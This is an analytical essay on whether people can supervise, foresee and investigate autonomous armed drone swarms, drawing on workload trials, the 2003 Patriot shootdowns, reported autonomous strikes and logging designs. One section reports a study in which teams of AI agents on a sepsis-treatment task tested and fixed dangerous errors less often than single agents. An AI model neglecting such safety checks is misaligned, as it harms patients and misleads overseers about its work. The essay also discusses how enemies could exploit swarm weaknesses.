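Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload at Fort Campbell by recording heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and the noise in the room. A trained program turned these into a workload score every five seconds. Only about 3 per cent of the 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts indicated overload. Some shifts lasted more than three hours, and on the main days of the exercise the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles as well as simulated ones.

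This is impressive, but some of the vehicles were simulated. Rain moved four of the 12 shifts to a hotel conference room, where every vehicle was simulated. On the day important visitors came to watch, one commander launched 74 different real vehicles in 35 minutes. The next day the same commander had more than 100 working at once, the number in the paper's title, but those were simulated. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to build the system. Other team members changed batteries and watched for danger on the ground.

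The workload scores do not include a direct measurement of the effort of watching, which is the heaviest part of a supervisor's work. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft instead. Each score also drew on 30 seconds of readings, so it would blur the workload during a 12-second emergency with the workload before or after it.

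The commanders' worst moments are a better guide than the average to whether an operator could stop an attack. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through. Another lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the same commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. In both cases the commander was struggling to find out what was going on, which a supervisor also has to do when an armed swarm misbehaves.

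One incident came close to a real test of the veto. On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, the commander launched a mission at 13:31, but the display received no data from the vehicles. Older-model drones began falling from the sky almost at once. Colleagues were asking for the drones to return, but the commander could not issue orders until the data came back. The commander began ordering them home about six minutes after the launch.

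On another occasion, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept sending out vehicles. "We were flying blind," one commander said. At 25 metres a second, the drone that committed at 1,000 metres would have reached its target in 40 seconds, so an operator with such a display would have had at most 10 seconds to stop it.

The same commander described feeling "red lined" when they could no longer let the software choose the vehicles. The software would assign real and simulated drones alike, and a real one launched by mistake could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one. OFFSET commanders usually managed a swarm without having to judge its individual choices, but doing so when a mistake could hurt somebody took up all of this commander's attention.

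The trials did not test whether a commander could recognise a wrong target. Printed tags stood in for bombs, enemy fighters and civilians, and the software looked up the meaning of each tag a drone read, so nobody had to identify a real object. Adams and colleagues accept that a system which recognises real objects would make more errors and might increase the workload. They had also tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. A commander who doubted what a drone had found would therefore often have had no picture to check.

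### Noticing one drone among many

Hunt and colleagues tested how well people notice a fault, the first step in stopping a swarm in time, in an online study with 34 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated how hard the task had felt.

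Adding or removing two to four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Participants were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more drones than when its size stayed the same, and more accurate when it shrank by that much. Some said they felt relieved when the number of drones dropped. But after a small reduction, participants on the whole rated the task at least as hard as when the swarm had already been that smaller size in the previous clip. A swarm shrinks as its drones hit their targets or are shot down, so operators may still feel the strain of the larger swarm late in an attack.

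The study measured noticing and perceived workload. Its participants knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, whereas someone supervising a swarm may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can report a missing drone. That leaves people with the harder job of spotting a drone that is flying normally towards the wrong target.

### When explanations get in the way

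Designers might hope to shorten the next step, understanding, by having the software explain what each drone is doing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. Participants watched recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of four drones searching for a person. In some recordings the software was wrong. One drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person, and another reported mist where there was none.

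When two events happened at once, 64 per cent of the workers understood both if the screen showed a brief note beside each drone, compared with 48 per cent if it showed detailed explanations. This difference is uncertain because each worker saw only one of five recordings. If the groups were about equal, each had some 16 people, and the difference is only two or three workers. But the result fits the workers' most common complaint, that things happened too fast. It also fits an earlier exercise with 26 students, in which 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that occurred together.

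Participants in the experiment also showed clear signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed the drone that had mistaken an object for a person. The workers answered 62.5 per cent of the questions about the situation correctly when a single drone was right, but only 23 per cent when it was wrong. Being busy made them check less. About four in five looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to when there was one event on the screen, but only about one in five looked at both videos when there were two.

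Participants did much better when the software alerted them that a drone needed help. In one recording, a drone had a mechanical failure and a blinking icon showed that it needed manual control. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed and said they would have taken over. But software can raise this alarm only for a fault it has detected. To avoid overloading people with information, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also left out the detailed explanation whenever the software's confidence was high, so a drone making a high-confidence mistake drew less attention than one with low confidence.

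Unlike the OFFSET trials, this study tested judgment, because participants had to work out whether a drone had correctly interpreted what it saw. It tested only part of a weapon operator's job, because participants watched recordings, so they couldn't stop a drone and no lives were at stake. Better training may help, but it probably won't remove the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a study of pilots that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users.

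### The Patriot shootdowns

Soldiers in charge of live missiles have trusted a display that was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, batteries of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first was a British Tornado bomber. A battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot it down on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the dot on their screen was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile. US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified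 the plane as friendly. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report quotes the command as saying that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules.

Sixty seconds is nearly four times the 16 seconds that the operator needed in the drone example, so the Patriot crew probably had time to hold fire. But they had little reason to doubt the display and good reason to fear for their lives. Besides time, an operator needs a source of information other than the system that may be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with poor links to other radars and sometimes a weak link to its own headquarters.

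According to *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, commanders reacted to the first shootdown by adding a pause. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

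The officer either had not known about the automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure. The officer had enough time during the pause but misunderstood what would end it. Swarm designers could easily cause the same misunderstanding, for instance with a "resume" button that gets the drones flying again and also lets them attack.

The crew had one more chance to prevent the loss, because a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting, and held that there had been enough evidence to justify doing so. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) similarly warns that operators may remain formally responsible after they can no longer interrupt the swarm in practice.

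### What the reviews of Patriot found

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

With numbers like these, even very good software raises many false alarms. Suppose it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would give about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A swarm searching farmland for rocket launchers faces the same problem, because it will fly over far more tractors than launchers.

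Hawley attributes the shootdowns to the way the Army used automation. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else would be flying. Patriot worked in crowded skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. In 1992, Hawley had warned against relying on that mode. According to Breaking Defense, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

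Michael Vane, the general who ordered the human-factors review, had asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, lists a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among his concerns. Nobody has a very good answer to his question. People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens, and the more reliable a swarm becomes, the less practice its operator gets at catching its mistakes.

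The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training, but more control can make a defensive system less effective. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles did any damage. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that human involvement slows such a system and makes it less likely to hit a fast target. A few extra seconds of checking could lead to deaths when a gun or missile is protecting people from an incoming warhead, but they matter little in an attack on a parked launcher.

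Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the skies, and the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, except to defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. Coyle argued that if the system could not tell a plane from a missile, it needed much stricter rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. If the Tornado had flown in a corridor where Patriots could not fire, its crew might have survived even if nobody in the battery had noticed anything wrong.

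## Can a commander foresee what a swarm will do without contact?

Once a swarm is out of radio contact, all its safeguards must have been set in advance, as safe corridors for returning aircraft are. The commander must predict what the drones will do, and also who and what will be in front of them when they do it. The second prediction gets less reliable with every hour, even if the software does exactly what its engineers intended.

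Press reports describe three recent cases in which armed drones chose their own targets. None clearly involved a swarm, but they show what people decided before launch and how much anyone could learn afterwards.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event that ten quadcopters had hunted Russian soldiers by themselves in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

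According to craigssmith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, people chose the time and place, launched the drones towards the front, and switched them to an onboard mode that searched for targets inside a defined area. The software controlled everything else, with no video feed or other link to a person. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

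An order like that makes the software easy to predict. If the drones attack whatever they find, the commander doesn't need to know how well they tell a soldier from a farmer, but must be certain that there are no farmers in the area. What the commander can foresee then depends almost entirely on the last look at the area, as it does before an artillery barrage.

According to the website AI Directory, pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the number as two. Without video, the team could hardly tell which drone had killed whom or what the others had attacked.

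This account rests on the word of a businessman who makes drones, given two years after the event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed. AVBrief reports that the company has not repeated the test.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the ten drones a swarm, but nothing in the public accounts indicates that the drones exchanged information or divided up targets. Ten drones that each search the same field alone are closer to a salvo than a swarm. Two of them might attack the same soldier because they share no information.

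### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once it got close, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

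Investigators learned far more than anyone did at Bakhmut, partly because some of the Russian drones failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, lists their findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate and the kinds of target it was trained to attack. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) makes the same point about the code.

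This evidence shows fairly well what people had fixed beforehand. It shows less about what the software determined, because a list of objects the drone could recognise does not show what its camera saw in the last seconds. The evidence also comes mostly from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. This case is still much better documented than the other fatal one. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls it the first documented instance of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

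A single drone killed these people. The group was not transmitting, so its members were not bidding for targets by radio. Silent drones can coordinate by sight, as Russia's V2U drones do with their coloured wings, but nobody has reported that in this attack.

Whoever programmed the flight probably could not have foreseen that particular wall. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the drone was a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", and a real city contains many things that a simulation leaves out. But even without knowing the software, anyone who sends waves of explosive drones into a city can foresee that some will miss and that people will be nearby.

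### A test range in Sweden

People kept far more control in a Swedish trial in January 2026. A BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from the company Scaleout, flew over a snowy range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that people defined the mission, started it and kept a pilot ready, who was never needed. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that humans had drawn. The trial used only one drone, so it did not test coordination.

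Accounts of the radio link seem to conflict. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes drones that need "zero external comms", while InternetUA describes a continuous connection during the exercise. Both could be right if the software did not need the connection and people kept it open for safety. In that case, the trial is evidence that a small drone can select a target with its onboard computer, but weaker evidence about a drone that nobody can reach, because a pilot could have taken over at any moment.

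The public record of the trial is also limited. People knew afterwards which vehicle the drone had hit, and they could presumably have followed the flight over an open link. But the coverage gives no figures on how often the software ranks objects wrongly, and InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event does not mention the strike.

A commander planning to use such a drone would also want to know which targets it ranks second and third. This hardly matters on a range, but in a real attack the armoured vehicle may have driven off by the time the drone arrives, and the drone would then attack the next target on its list.

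### How information ages

When a commander checks an area before launch, the result describes the area at the moment of the check. For an idea of how fast it goes out of date, assume that civilians enter at random at an average rate of 0.05 arrivals an hour, or one every 20 hours. The rate is invented. The chance that nobody arrives in a given hour is e^(−0.05), or about 95 per cent. For a longer period the chances for each hour multiply, so the chance of at least one arrival within t hours is

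1 − e^(−0.05t)

An area four times as large would have about four times as many arrivals, or 0.2 an hour, if people enter every part of it equally often.

| Hours since the check | At least one arrival | Area four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% |
| 6 | 26% | 70% |
| 24 | 70% | 99% |
| 48 | 91% | Over 99.9% |

The earlier sample order gave ten drones 40 minutes. At the lower rate, the chance of an arrival in that time is 3 per cent. A commander willing to accept a 10 per cent chance could allow about two hours. After two days, the commander could place almost no reliance on the check.

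A visitor who enters the area may not be killed, since they may be three kilometres from the nearest rocket launcher or leave before the swarm attacks anything. If every visitor stays exactly an hour, the chance that somebody is in the area at any one moment never rises above about 5 per cent, even after 48 hours. But even with these short visits, if the swarm makes ten attacks spread over two days, the chance that somebody is there during at least one of them is 39 per cent. If visitors remain in the area, as a family sheltering in a cellar might, the chance that someone is there at hour 48 is the full 91 per cent.

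People also arrive in groups rather than at random. They return to a village when the shelling stops or flee along a road together, so an area can stay empty for a day and then fill up in ten minutes. A commander who knows about a planned evacuation can predict arrivals better than the formula, but may do much worse without that knowledge.

Other facts go out of date in the same way. Friendly troops may advance into the area faster than planned, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire ten hours after launch. The commander would know about either change, but a swarm without contact would still follow the old order.

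### What a camera can correct

Drones carry cameras that provide images only seconds old. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI for this reason, as an ordinary shell or unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit. They have a point, because a drone could find that the launcher has left, or that people are standing beside it, and hold its fire if its orders provide for that. A group could do better, since one drone may detect people whom a wall hides from another.

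The benefit depends on how often the drones notice someone. Suppose they detect the people present in four cases out of five. If visitors stay, there is a 91 per cent chance that someone is there after 48 hours, and an 18 per cent chance that someone is there whom the drones have missed. Without cameras, the risk reaches 18 per cent only four hours after the check. Cameras therefore extend the time before the risk reaches that level from 4 hours to 48, but it is still several times the risk in the first hour.

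A drone's camera cannot show people in a cellar or under a roof, and adding more drones helps little because they all miss the same people. Other facts are not visible at all. A ceasefire, for instance, doesn't change how a launcher looks from the air.

Software also recognises only what people have trained it to recognise. The reports on the Zaporizhzhia drone mention objects it was trained to attack, but no training to recognise objects it should avoid. It failed to get round a building even though it had a working computer, a camera and images of the terrain.

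### Testing drones one at a time

Engineers can test a drone alone to predict how it will respond to what its camera shows. But in a swarm, much of what a drone responds to comes from other drones, so testing it alone leaves out many of the conditions that affect its behavior.

In an invented case, two drones look at a tractor. Each drone's software estimates from its own camera that the chance of the tractor being a launcher is 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Neither drone may attack below 80 per cent, so when tested alone, neither attacks, however long it watches. When the drones can exchange messages, the software treats each message it receives as new evidence and multiplies the odds in it by the odds from its own camera.

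| Step | Odds | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| A looks at the tractor | 1.5 | 60% |
| B combines A's message with its own view | 2.25 | 69% |
| A combines B's message with its own view | 3.4 | 77% |
| B combines A's new message with its own view | 5.1 | 84% |

Drone B attacks, although neither drone has seen anything new since the first look. The two have passed the same weak evidence back and forth, counting it as new each time. Engineers can prevent this by labelling every reading with its source drone and the time it was taken, but only if they anticipate the problem, which tests of single drones would not reveal, however many they ran.

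Testing whole groups is the obvious remedy, and armies have begun to do it. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes how Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that then picked out targets among woodlands on Salisbury Plain in England. Janes reports that the company Applied Intuition UK tested a group of eight vehicles in Britain in April 2026 with pilots standing by, and that humans would decide on any lethal force in real use. Live-fire tests can involve smaller groups, such as the three drones in Auterion's January test.

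It takes many flights to rule out a rare fault. A swarm that goes badly wrong in one flight out of 50 has a 0.98^30, or 55 per cent, chance of passing 30 tests in a row. A commander would need about 150 flights without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower than one in 50. Flying ten drones 150 times is expensive, especially if the tests destroy them, so developers depend heavily on simulation. Applied Intuition UK calls simulation a key accelerator of its work. A simulation can run thousands of missions overnight, but it includes only the jamming, weather and mistakes that people have programmed into it.

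### Conditions an enemy creates

Even after 150 flights without a fault, a commander has evidence only about how the swarm behaves in the conditions of those flights. If each of ten drones can be working, destroyed, or flying with a dead radio, the group can be in 3^10 = 59,049 states, not counting differences in where the drones are or what they can see. Testers who sample these states will find the common faults but could easily miss one that occurs only when the two drones nearest a target lose their radios at the same moment.

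In peacetime, a fault triggered by jamming might turn up once in several thousand flights. In war, an enemy who discovers it can cause it deliberately by placing a jammer near the target. The failure rate from testing then means very little, because the enemy decides how often the bad conditions occur, whereas in peacetime they arise by chance from things like weather and breakdowns.

An enemy can learn such weaknesses from wrecks. If Ukrainian experts could read which objects the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to attack, they could also build decoys of those objects or disguise the real ones. Encryption would make that harder, but an enemy can still watch a few dozen attacks and notice, for instance, that whenever a swarm loses the drone heading for one target, the remaining drones abandon a different target.

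Testers can hire people to play the enemy, let them study the drones, and reward them for making the swarm misbehave. This is probably the most useful test for a commander because it comes closest to the real problem. But it only covers what a few people thought of in the time they had.

### Teams of AI agents

Research on software unrelated to weapons provides some evidence of how far a group's behavior can differ from that of its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent (a language model that works on a task by itself) with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. They ran most arrangements about 30 times.

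In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other main task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views and keep out misinformation, and it was impossible to fully achieve both.

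With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. On the news task, the same model's teams scored only 3 points below the single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. No one could have predicted the team's results on one task from its results on the other or from the single agent's behaviour.

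Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to the part they had been given. They ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they found its dangerous mistakes less often, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but for much less of the difference on the news task.

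A swarm can fail in a roughly similar way. When A's radio dies and both A and B hit the truck beside the apartment block, each drone has carried out its task, but none was assigned to count the warheads.

Of the remedies tested in the study, a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system raised the teams' sepsis score by about 15 points on average. Adding an agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, brought the increase to about 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Mission limits are somewhat like the document, since every drone can carry a copy. The agent in charge is harder to reproduce. A lead drone could take the role, but an enemy can shoot it down, and drones that lose contact with it would have only the mission limits.

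This comparison is limited. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's Claude models, which wrote software and consulting proposals in cooperative teams without enemy jamming. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts which agents had tested, noticed or fixed something. Drones that bid for targets by a fixed rule cannot leave a problem to a colleague as a language model can, so the 59 points are not an estimate of how much worse a swarm would behave than a single drone. The study still suggests that good results from one member, or from the group on one kind of mission, may be a poor guide to how the group will behave on another. The comparison would be closer if developers let drones negotiate through language models.

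### Why mines are easier to foresee

Militaries have long used weapons that act alone for months. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in a sense, because a footstep can set it off. Sea mines are a closer comparison to a swarm, because navies use them against large military objects across wide areas. A cable holds a moored mine in place, and the mine explodes when a ship touches it or when its sensors detect the right magnetic field, sound or change in water pressure.

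Information about a minefield becomes outdated, just as information about a swarm's search area does. At 0.05 arrivals an hour, a ship is practically certain to enter within a month. A navy that lays mines therefore has to warn ships away rather than rely on an earlier check for ferries. The 1907 Hague Convention requires such warnings as soon as military needs allow.

A warning works because a mine stays where it is. If a minesweeper destroys one mine, the others do not move to cover the gap. The commander can mark the dangerous areas on a chart, which will still be accurate months later unless a mooring cable breaks. Jean-Marc Rickli, another researcher quoted by Al-Monitor, contrasts this with AI-enabled drones that can adapt to their surroundings and attack a target nobody chose in advance.

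If each of ten mines endangers everything within 50 metres, together they threaten about 0.08 square kilometres. The ten drones in the sample order can strike anywhere in 16 square kilometres, about 200 times that area, but they have to stop after 40 minutes. When area is multiplied by time, the total for the mines over a month is about five times the total for the drones. So a swarm with a tight time limit may be less dangerous to passers-by than a minefield, even though its commander knows less about where it will strike. The swarm loses this advantage if its time limit is longer than about three and a half hours.

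Weapons such as Israel's Harpy fall between mines and swarms. The Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a drone that can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, according to InternetUA. Because it moves, nobody can mark on a chart exactly where it will attack. But it reacts only to radar signals, and few civilians carry radar transmitters, so a commander can foresee its effects better than those of an autonomous drone that hunts for trucks.

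### Days without contact

The actions of a swarm that combined a mine's endurance with a drone's freedom would be the hardest to foresee. There seems to be no public evidence that any military has fielded one that operates for days without contact, though secret programmes may exist. None of the three cases above comes close, and the recent British and American group tests had people on hand.

Small quadcopters usually stay up for less than an hour, and carrying a warhead shortens that. A drone could last longer by landing near a road and waiting with its motors off. Uncrewed boats and submarines can carry enough energy for much longer missions, so swarms that stay out for days may appear first at sea, though this is a guess.

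The evidence for single drones that choose their own targets is firmer and growing. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Meduza. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that his country is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. These reports support a forecast that drones will spend longer out of contact. They do not show that drones will be able to divide targets among themselves, which requires communication links that work despite enemy jamming.

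A commander can predict the worst that a well-tested swarm is likely to do on a 40-minute flight over a small area that has just been checked, even without knowing which drone will hit what. On a 48-hour flight, the commander would be relying on cameras to detect nearly everything that had changed since launch, and on tests that an enemy would have had two days to get around.

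## Can the reasons for a strike be recovered afterwards?

After a bad strike, investigators can try to find out why it happened. Suppose a swarm sent to hunt rocket launchers has destroyed a tractor. Investigators would want to know what the swarm did, which bid or rule sent a drone to that spot, and why the drone's software classified the tractor as a launcher. Each question requires different evidence, and investigators may well have enough to answer one but not the others.

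| What investigators want to know | Evidence they need |
|---|---|
| What did the swarm do? | Flight tracks, craters, wreckage, video |
| Which bid or rule produced the attack? | Bids and messages between drones, their timing, and the software's settings |
| Why did the software take a tractor for a launcher? | The original image and the exact version of the image classifier |

Armies already have a strong reason to collect the evidence in the top row, because they want to know whether an attack worked. In July 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a contest for uncrewed boats that carry at least two attack drones. The drones must be able to strike and send back an assessment of the damage (Smith, 2026, *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*). An officer could learn from this that a drone blew up a tractor, but not why the drone attacked it. *UNIDIR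 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets a higher standard by calling for people to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether those who used it had reasonably anticipated the effects.

### What a good record contains

In his Lieber Institute essay, Oktenli writes that a well-designed after-action record can show when the sensors agreed and disagreed, the probability the software assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, when each step happened, and whether the software alternated between conclusions before settling on one.

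A record that keeps only a drone's final confidence figure can make two different decisions look the same. One drone might classify a vehicle as a launcher at 85 per cent confidence and stay there. Another might switch between "tractor" and "launcher" six times and happen to be at 85 per cent for "launcher" when it commits to the attack.

When a group makes a decision, the record also has to show how its members reached it. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a log for software agents that deliberate over proposals. The log stores the version and settings of the rules, each agent's scores and objections, how support changed from round to round, and what ended the process. A similar log for a swarm could show whether bidding stopped because the drones agreed or because time ran out. If time ran out, some drones may have attacked while others still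 had a different plan.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI that helps coordinate medical care, also records the alternatives the software considered. It seals a digital fingerprint of the software's information before an action is proposed, so reviewers can judge the decision by the information the system had at the time. This would help after a strike, when people are tempted to judge in hindsight, as Hawley thought the Army board did over the Patriot shootdown. Both designs come from civilian software, so neither has had to survive jamming or an explosion.

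Storage is not much of an obstacle. A drone that logs 200 bytes ten times a second produces 4.8 megabytes in a 40-minute mission. Ten drones produce 48 megabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card. Video takes far more space, but a drone could keep only the images it based a decision on.

### Why drone B changed its target

In the three-drone example, B turned from target 2 to target 1 after the enemy brought down A. A complete record might look like this, with invented times:

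| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The auction gives A target 1, B target 2 and C target 3 |
| 12:03:10 | A reports damage to a motor, then falls silent |
| 12:03:15 | B and C have heard nothing for five seconds and mark A as lost |
| 12:03:16 | B bids 3 for target 1, and C bids 9 |
| 12:03:17 | B takes target 1 and drops target 2 |

Investigators can enter the recorded bids into the auction software and check that it gives the same result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, argues more generally that people can reproduce a decision from its recorded inputs if software made it by a fixed rule.

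Suppose that B and C both hit their targets and exploded, and that the operator's computer had received B's change of target but none of A's messages. B may have turned because the enemy shot A down. Or a strong headwind may have raised A's cost for target 1 from 2 to 5, while A's cost for target 2 stayed at 4. B's bid of 3 would then win target 1, A would take target 2, and C would keep target 3. If the enemy shot A down after this swap, investigators would find the same result, with targets 1 and 3 destroyed and target 2 untouched.

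The difference matters to the engineers who have to fix the software. If B was replacing a lost drone, they should look at how long the software waits before it treats a neighbouring drone that has stopped transmitting as lost. If A and B swapped, they should look at how it calculates costs. The position of A's wreck might show which happened, if anyone can reach it.

B's log would not always help either. It would contain the same five seconds of silence whether A had crashed or only lost its radio. Two craters at target 1 would suggest that A kept flying, so investigators may need to inspect the ground even with a perfect copy of B's log.

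### What explosions and jamming destroy

Designers can protect a record by having the drones copy their logs to one another. The whole swarm's record would take up 48 megabytes, small enough for every drone to carry, so it could be recovered if just one drone returned. But if all ten drones explode on their targets, every copy is destroyed. To avoid this, the commander would have to keep one drone back, perhaps an unarmed scout.

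A drone could also transmit the picture that led it to attack. A compressed image of 100 kilobytes takes five seconds to send at 160 kilobits a second, so it could arrive during the 12-second final run in the earlier example. That would be too late for the operator to veto the attack, but investigators would have the image afterwards.

Jamming can defeat both methods. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions behind enemy lines, no one can verify what the drones' cameras captured or what the drones targeted, even after the strikes. This slightly overstates the problem, since craters can show what the drones hit, and Ukrainian experts recovered target data from Russian drones that had failed to explode. He is probably right about the cameras, unless a drone survives with its images. Relying on unexploded drones is also a poor arrangement, because investigators would have the least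 evidence about the weapons that work best.

Even if every log survives, somebody has to combine them. The drones' clocks can drift apart, especially if the enemy is jamming the satellite signals the drones use to set them. If drone A's clock is two seconds fast, the merged log may show drone B reacting to an event before it happened. Engineers can correct some of these errors by numbering the messages between drones, since no drone can receive a message before another has sent it.

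The reasons for a strike are harder to recover when the drones disagreed during the mission. In the case of the broken radio, A's log would list A as the drone attacking target 1, and B's log would list A as lost. Each log would accurately record the information that drone was acting on. An investigator who changed one log to match the other would erase the reason for the double strike. The combined record therefore has to preserve the information each drone had at each moment, as well as what was actually happening.

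Longo warns that explanations alone may not reveal how a swarm coordinated or how its group behaviour emerged. He wants explanations linked to records of where the data came from, which software version was running, and what happened during the mission.

### Honest records of false information

The government that owns the swarm may have a reason to alter the record of a bad strike. Engineers can make alterations detectable with a hash chain. For each entry, software calculates a short digital fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

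fingerprint of entry 5 = hash(entry 5, fingerprint of entry 4)

If someone changes entry 3 in the record, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Someone who controls the whole record could recalculate them all, so the drones or their base should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes, which even a poor radio link can carry. The chain does not reveal anything the software never recorded.

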